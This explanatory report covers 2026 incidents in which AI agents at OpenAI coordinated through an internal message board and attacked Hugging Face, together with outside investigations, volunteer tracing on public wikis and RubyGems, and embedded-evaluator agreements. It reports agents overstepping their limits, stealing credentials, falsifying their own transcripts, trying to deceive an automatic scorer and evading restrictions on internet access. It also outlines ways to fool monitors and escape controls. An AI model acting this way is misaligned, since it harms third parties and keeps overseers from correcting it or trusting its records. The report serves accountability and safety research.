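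For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple text search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, including 93 to the exact action that posted the message. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the board's activity that week. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both, but it did show that the earlier selection was inadequate.

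With fuller records, the investigators corrected some basic misunderstandings. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages and reasoning, referred to a stage in a joint project. The fuller records showed that it was usually the name of a single agent, which sent hundreds of assignments to others and accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

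On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained these falsifications. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed cases that the investigators knew about from other work. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not exclude subtler ones, and the transcripts were their main evidence. An auditor who works from a developer's logs has to ask whether the model could have altered them, as well as whether the developer has left anything out.

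When they returned, the investigators had more time as well as more transcripts, and OpenAI had raised the rate at which they could run its models from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. With more time, they might have found some of the falsified records in the smaller set, but they could not have worked out who had instructed whom while most of the agents were missing. The later transcripts contained agents the investigators had never seen, because OpenAI's selection method had left them out, whereas the last transcripts in Goyal and colleagues' experiment were mostly repeats.

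### Where the two accounts differ

The investigators could eventually describe the week in detail. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

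OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26, and the two accounts disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, which the agents had looked for online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out, about two days before the break-in, how to generate the right answer to any of the tasks. But they expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

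The investigators' evidence on motive is less clear than this summary suggests. They had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the analysts marked 97 as interested in the scorer but also 89 as interested in solutions or in the records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The timing is stronger evidence, since agents that could already generate the answers had little need to steal them. The motive also affects the remedy, because keeping test answers out of reach would not stop agents from trying to deceive whatever checks their work.

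The reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors read different logs, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases, but neither report resolves the point. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

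Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators only summarize the prompt in their answer to the second of their seven questions, saying that it told agents to use one specified software flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators that the prompt did not encourage the attack, although the investigators are more credible on this point than OpenAI would be.

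### AI analysts from the same family of models

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

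The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

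Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of an analyst lying, but they doubt they would have caught one. GPT-5.6 Sol had just cooperated with other agents in conduct it recognised as out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a comparable investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time they had. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that one researcher jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

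The weakness affects some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board and the sequence of events rest partly on message records and simple text searches, which the investigators could check against each other. Findings that something was rare or absent depend much more on the analysts. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that agents seldom tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automatic checks. An analyst inclined to read agents charitably would report this whether or not it was true. A model from another company might have been a better reader, though OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its confidential records to a competitor.

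### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues say, with some justification, that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, provided more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete. METR also sees a place for narrow first investigations, which can establish basic facts quickly.

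METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

Critics argue that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, could delete what it wanted from the report, paid for the computing, and could decline to invite the same investigators again. They say OpenAI got credit for an outside inquiry without facing a real one. They also object that three investigators were too few, and that using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records would fail completely if the models were colluding. Some want a body with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate transport accidents without the operator's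 invitation.

The critics are right about the terms, but there is little sign that OpenAI used its powers to soften the main findings. These include 700 agents joining an attack, widespread attempts to tamper with records, and a motive that differs from the one in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. Wijk and colleagues describe what the agents did in one week of July, but do not say whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The only detailed evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, and some of it is unflattering to the company.

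### Warnings that OpenAI's staff already had

OpenAI's own staff found faults before the attack. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in the same hacking test, which were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

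The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. While investigating, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

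The failure therefore happened mostly after faults were found and before they were fixed. People with full access had each seen part of the problem. They repaired a flaw in one piece of software, but the agents kept looking for others. An outside evaluator with the same access in May might have understood the pattern sooner or pressed harder for the test to stop. The investigation cannot show this, because the investigators arrived afterwards and knew what they were looking for. It is also a weak test of contributor diversity, because the three investigators worked in the same field as OpenAI's staff, though for different employers.

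Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the two companies connected the events on July 20 when they compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face could discover the intrusion without access to the model because it happened on Hugging Face's own systems, but a victim can only make this kind of discovery once the harm has begun.

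OpenAI made its most urgent fixes before the investigators arrived. It stopped the test, cut many of the research environment's connections and, by July 25, halted all use and training of the research model. It has since extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, with round-the-clock alerts for the most serious cases. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the work of METR and Redwood informed its analysis, but it does not credit them with any particular fix. The investigators had agreed not to ask certain questions, including whether the fixes are good enough.

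### Harm from a model with no outside users

The attack shows that a fully closed model can harm people who never use it. The harm resulted from a fault that staff had noticed but only partly repaired, which supports the claim that unfixed faults cause harm.

It is less clear that closure caused the harm. OpenAI was running both models without the safeguards it builds into its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software from its coding product could cut a model's tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had public users, it joined the attack under the same conditions as the research model. A company testing an open-weight model in the same environment could have had the same accident.

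Closure limited who could study the research model. Before the attack on Hugging Face, only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. Afterwards, OpenAI invited three outsiders to read its records, but none could run it. Closure also let OpenAI shut down the model and lock away its weights, but the attack was over by then. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

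## How volunteers traced OpenAI's agents on public websites

On September 4, 2026, nine days after OpenAI's invited investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack, four researchers with no access to the company published evidence of an earlier incident. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that had used a German programming wiki to help one another cheat.

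Sydney Von Arx is chief executive of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, and Spencer Kitts worked for it as a contractor. Cormac Slade Byrd is an AI researcher and, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, a former quantitative trader. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

### How they found the wiki

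After the Hugging Face attack, the four looked for signs of AI agents elsewhere on the internet. A browser normally sends a GET request to read a page and a POST request to submit something, so a company that wants its agents to read the web without changing it might allow GET requests and block POST requests. But some old websites also accept changes through GET requests, and one of the researchers' methods relied on this. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software have this weakness. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked a further question, they got the name UseModWiki, a program more than twenty years old.

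The German site, DSEWiki, appears to run on a version of that program. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, concludes that OpenAI had relied on the block on POST requests and that its agents had searched for wikis where they could get around it. The researchers found the agents by searching for the same kind of site.

DSEWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents began posting lists of links there on May 24, and a moderator noticed them on June 2 and removed them as spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2. So someone outside OpenAI saw the activity within ten days, but nobody outside the company publicly identified its source until September.

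### What the agents posted

The agents were answering rounds of questions that they had to look up online. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, and agents left answers and links for others to use. They also shared ways around the limits on their internet access. Some looked for security flaws in the wiki or impersonated its moderators. Others tried to predict their next questions by working out the random process that chose them. When agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

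Published totals for these posts differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, and Stanciuc (2026) repeats that figure in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. ICT Business gives nearly 17,000 edits that the researchers attributed to agents, and Von Arx and colleagues give about 18,000 posts. The Reuters figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with both other totals. The total of 18,000 may include posts on other wikis or posts whose authorship is less certain, but none of these accounts explains the difference. Anyone can make their own count, because the researchers published their data and Willison turned it into a searchable database.

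Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names. The agents chose these names themselves, and one agent could have used several, so the count is a poor estimate of how many agents took part.

### How strong the link to OpenAI was

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, so the names alone are weak evidence. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. The two facts are more persuasive together. A hoaxer would have had to write thousands of detailed posts on a wiki that almost nobody read, months before anyone was known to be looking.

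*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and that the agents' activity then stopped abruptly. Von Arx and colleagues infer from this that OpenAI's staff found the posts and shut the agents down. The burst of edits in July fits this inference less well, although it concerned a different topic and may have come from a separate run.

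OpenAI later confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own. Other questions remained open because the researchers had only the posts and could not run the model or see the agents' instructions or private reasoning. They believe the agents were internal to OpenAI, but they could not establish whether the model behind them was fully closed. They also think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

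### A dozen more sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher from Bielefeld, Germany, was sharing sites it had not mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Other volunteers joined in through Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord.

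Counts of the additional sites vary. Von Arx and colleagues added ten to their own report, Nolan (2026) gives at least twelve in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, and Swarmchasers claimed likely activity on at least fourteen. The counts date from about the same week and probably differ because the groups required different amounts of proof. Axios cautions that most of the sites held only a handful of posts, much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not traced most of it to any company.

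Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of the sites, a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys that people carelessly left online, then used them to download crime figures from an FBI website. The agents got around limits on automated use but did not break into a private database, since the figures were public. DeGraff also linked the agents to Vanderbilt University, whose public visitor statistics had recorded their queries and one person's access key.

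These discoveries showed that the behaviour was widespread. Most were further examples of what the agents had done on the German wiki, but two others were more serious.

### RubyGems and the May activity on Hugging Face

On May 11, somebody uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. The library's security team noticed quickly and paused new registrations, but did not publicly identify the attacker. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded.

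Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and that the code looked as if a language model had written it. Willison finds it most convincing that the agents were fetching the same sort of material as the wiki agents, with similar tricks. This argument became stronger once OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

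That same month, Wiedermann-Möller found signs that OpenAI's agents had tested Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May 13, two months before the attack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the agents took over two users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Nobody found evidence that they got in, or that this activity was part of the July attack. Tom Hegel, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, reviewed the evidence and thought it matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Von Arx agreed with the attribution.

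Site owners could contribute their own server records, which the volunteers lacked. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the attack failed and that the foundation discovered the activity itself.

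### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts. The company described the incident as similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports that OpenAI was still reviewing the incident.

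Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". That denial does not address the other colleagues or how long the company had known. If Von Arx and colleagues are right about the visits to the wiki, somebody at OpenAI knew in June, though the people who stopped the agents may not have told senior officials.

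After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had already disclosed the May activity in its August report. That report mentioned that an agent had stolen a Hugging Face user's login details to open a biology-related file, but the researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described.

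### What the outsiders added

The RubyGems case is better evidence than the German wiki that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki, so the researchers there mainly informed the public. In the RubyGems case, two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their own agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the connection. If that is right, three people reading public packages noticed something that a company with the agents' full records had overlooked.

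The number of people searching clearly helped. The first group's data gave others names and phrases to look for, and they found a dozen more sites in less than a week. It is harder to show that the searchers' diversity helped. They had different employers and occupations, but several already worked on AI safety, and the search depended more on persistence and AI tools than on rare expertise. The wiki was German, but speaking German does not seem to have mattered, because the researchers found the wiki through its software and the agents' published messages are in English. OpenAI's own staff could have run the same searches, but the outsiders had a reason to look and were free to publish what they found.

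The volunteers could find only agents that had written somewhere public. They could not see the internal service on which the Hugging Face attackers exchanged messages, and a model that stayed inside the company's network would have left them nothing to read. The agents they found were also unusually easy to recognise, since so many used OpenAI's name. The volunteers cannot estimate how much they missed, because nobody outside OpenAI has a full list of what its agents did on the web. METR's investigators, by contrast, could check their transcripts against a copy of the internal board.

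The volunteers could investigate whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, a question OpenAI had excluded from the METR investigation. They found that it was, at least to the extent that other OpenAI agents had been coordinating and evading restrictions since May. They could not explain why the agents did this, because a public post can show that an agent shared an answer, but not whether its instructions permitted this or what it had been rewarded for in training.

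No technical repair clearly followed from the volunteers' work. The agents had left the German wiki two months before the report appeared, and RubyGems had fixed the flaw in July, after someone else discovered it. OpenAI did privately notify Hugging Face of the May activity that Wiedermann-Möller had found. It also sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident, though the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

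Wiedermann-Möller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. That is possible, but OpenAI's staff did notice other warnings, and the attack still happened.

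## Evaluators admitted into closed companies

The volunteers and the investigators whom OpenAI invited in August began work after its agents had misbehaved. Evaluators can also examine a company's internal models before an accident, if the company lets them in. METR tried this in early 2026 at four companies at once. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

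### METR's report on four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. The public report came out in May. Because it assesses companies rather than single models, METR can repeat the exercise at intervals without waiting for a product launch, which a fully closed model may never have.

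METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

To judge the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks (standard tests) and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, but did much worse when a task called for strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, gives two examples of poor performance. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance when they tried to distinguish 16 effective plans for evading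 the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four attempts.

The evidence on motive came partly from incidents that the companies had privately reported to METR. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment could have a much more ordinary motive, since, as 80,000 Hours explains, an agent running out of computing power before finishing its task has a reason to take more.

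Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned Claude, and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to his notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost at once if they had. A model would lack this advantage, because the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR could say this with some confidence only because the companies had told it about their models' internal design. Rein estimated that someone would catch a misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks.

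METR concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Nobody could have reached this conclusion by querying public models, since it depended on unreleased models and on what surrounded them. Rein's visit is also a rare case in which an outsider found faults inside a closed company and the company fixed some of them. Anthropic repaired one within a day of its discovery and was patching others as they came up, although Rein suspected that at least five to twenty basic flaws remained. Nobody can tell whether the repairs prevented any harm. Someone on Anthropic's staff had proposed the visit separately from METR's original plan. The other three companies had no such visitor, so the most detailed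 evidence of weak monitoring concerns Anthropic, which asked for the test.

The general warning seems to have had less effect than the specific findings. METR reported in May that the companies' monitoring varied in quality, but OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to training and testing only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### The terms METR calls weak

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements that required METR to submit its reports for approval. Even so, METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

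Any company could withdraw at any point before it had approved the release of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without mention.

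METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced the exit option and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. This is ordinary editing, but if an evaluator applies that test more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, its report will make the companies look better than the evidence warrants. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A legislator or customer therefore cannot learn from the report which of the four has the worst monitoring, though METR must be among the few organisations able to make an informed guess.

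METR stands by its conclusions. The weak terms probably undermine the broad finding about all four companies less than they undermine claims about any one company.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for letting evaluators in earlier and for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time, and the tests reveal little about how the company supervises it. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

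In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-member METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic gave the team company computers and desks, and lets them use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff do. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives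 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The first large product of METR's work there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. It assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which is hard to study from outside because much of the evidence is about how staff work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, beginning in August, before Anthropic announced the new access. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

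METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One source for the estimate was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

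Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than the spring report, in which readers could not tell that some material had been deleted. The redactions are still a serious limit, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There was no second evaluator, who might have reached a different figure from the same files.

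The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

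Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had, and querying Claude would not have revealed this. The difference also affected a judgement about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for risks from automated research.

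### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is to study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
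- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many solutions and gets rewards for good ones. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks, starting in early December.
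- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. The details of Apollo's and METR's terms at OpenAI come from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

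| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's own risk assessors have them | Selected models, data and records, which differ by assessor; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Choice of questions | A broad role, covering safety practices, incidents and training | One agreed subject each; METR sets its own priorities within a single training run |
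| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo plans two public reports; Transluce controls its text but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove nonpublic information; METR can disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affects their conclusions |
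| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing the work | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic; METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods; Transluce takes no payment but uses OpenAI's computing power |

One clear strength of OpenAI's scheme is its route for disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. METR has a different kind of leverage over Anthropic's redactions because it can tell the public about them.

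The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for fully closed systems. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that the model lies, the committee will learn of it but not the public, which has no other way of finding out. OpenAI could act on the finding, so the arrangement may still make the model safer, but outsiders will have no way to check.

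Delaying publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI said in September it wanted time to fix problems. Publishing a hole in a monitoring system before it is repaired is dangerous, and security researchers commonly give software makers time for the same reason. But a company might use the time to manage the news instead of fixing the fault.

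Apollo also cannot publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a team had ignored an alert, for example, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

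### The argument over "employee-like" access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several objections to the program that followed. Von Arx, whose Nightingale Collective had traced OpenAI's agents to the German wiki, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI first, so an employee worried about the company cannot easily speak to the evaluators in confidence.

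These restrictions could hide the kind of failure that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, when several OpenAI employees had each seen part of the problem. An evaluator who could read the staff's messages might have been more likely to connect these observations than one given only approved files.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, described the access as covering "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Even if so, that does not make the access comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says explicitly that its own is not. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary scheme and considers the partners credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI did not mention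 that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies had pledged to work with outside evaluators.

In early December, Apollo complained that it was getting less than even the November announcement had described. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, who called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still ...".

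Chen's reply disputes Meinke's description without saying what access was intended, and the word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might grant more later. The two sides may also have read the announcement differently, since OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data. But the claims that the announcement lists for Apollo to assess can help show whether the scope is adequate. Two of them are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training could help assess the first claim for that model, but would hardly help with the second. If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right to call the access insufficient for the claims.

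Apollo knowingly accepted the pilot as a compromise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its agreement let it explain its limits publicly, and the dispute came out less than a month after the scheme began, long before Apollo's first report was due. By contrast, a company that lost interest in METR's spring exercise could have left unnoticed.

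### A small pool of auditors

METR appears in nearly all of these arrangements. It assessed four companies in the spring, supplied two of the three investigators at OpenAI in August, and had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by November. Wijk and Cotra led the spring report and took part in the August investigation.

This concentration has advantages. Few people know how to assess a frontier model's behaviour, and a company can more easily trust a few evaluators with its secrets than dozens. An evaluator that returns can bargain for better terms. In the spring, METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material important. By November it had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An evaluator that has seen several companies can also recognise when one is doing something unusual, although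 METR chose not to publish such comparisons.

One drawback is that evaluators have limited capacity. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35, so the six at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of the organisation. Anthropic employs thousands. Assessing Anthropic's research speed, a single question at a single company, took about half a person-year.

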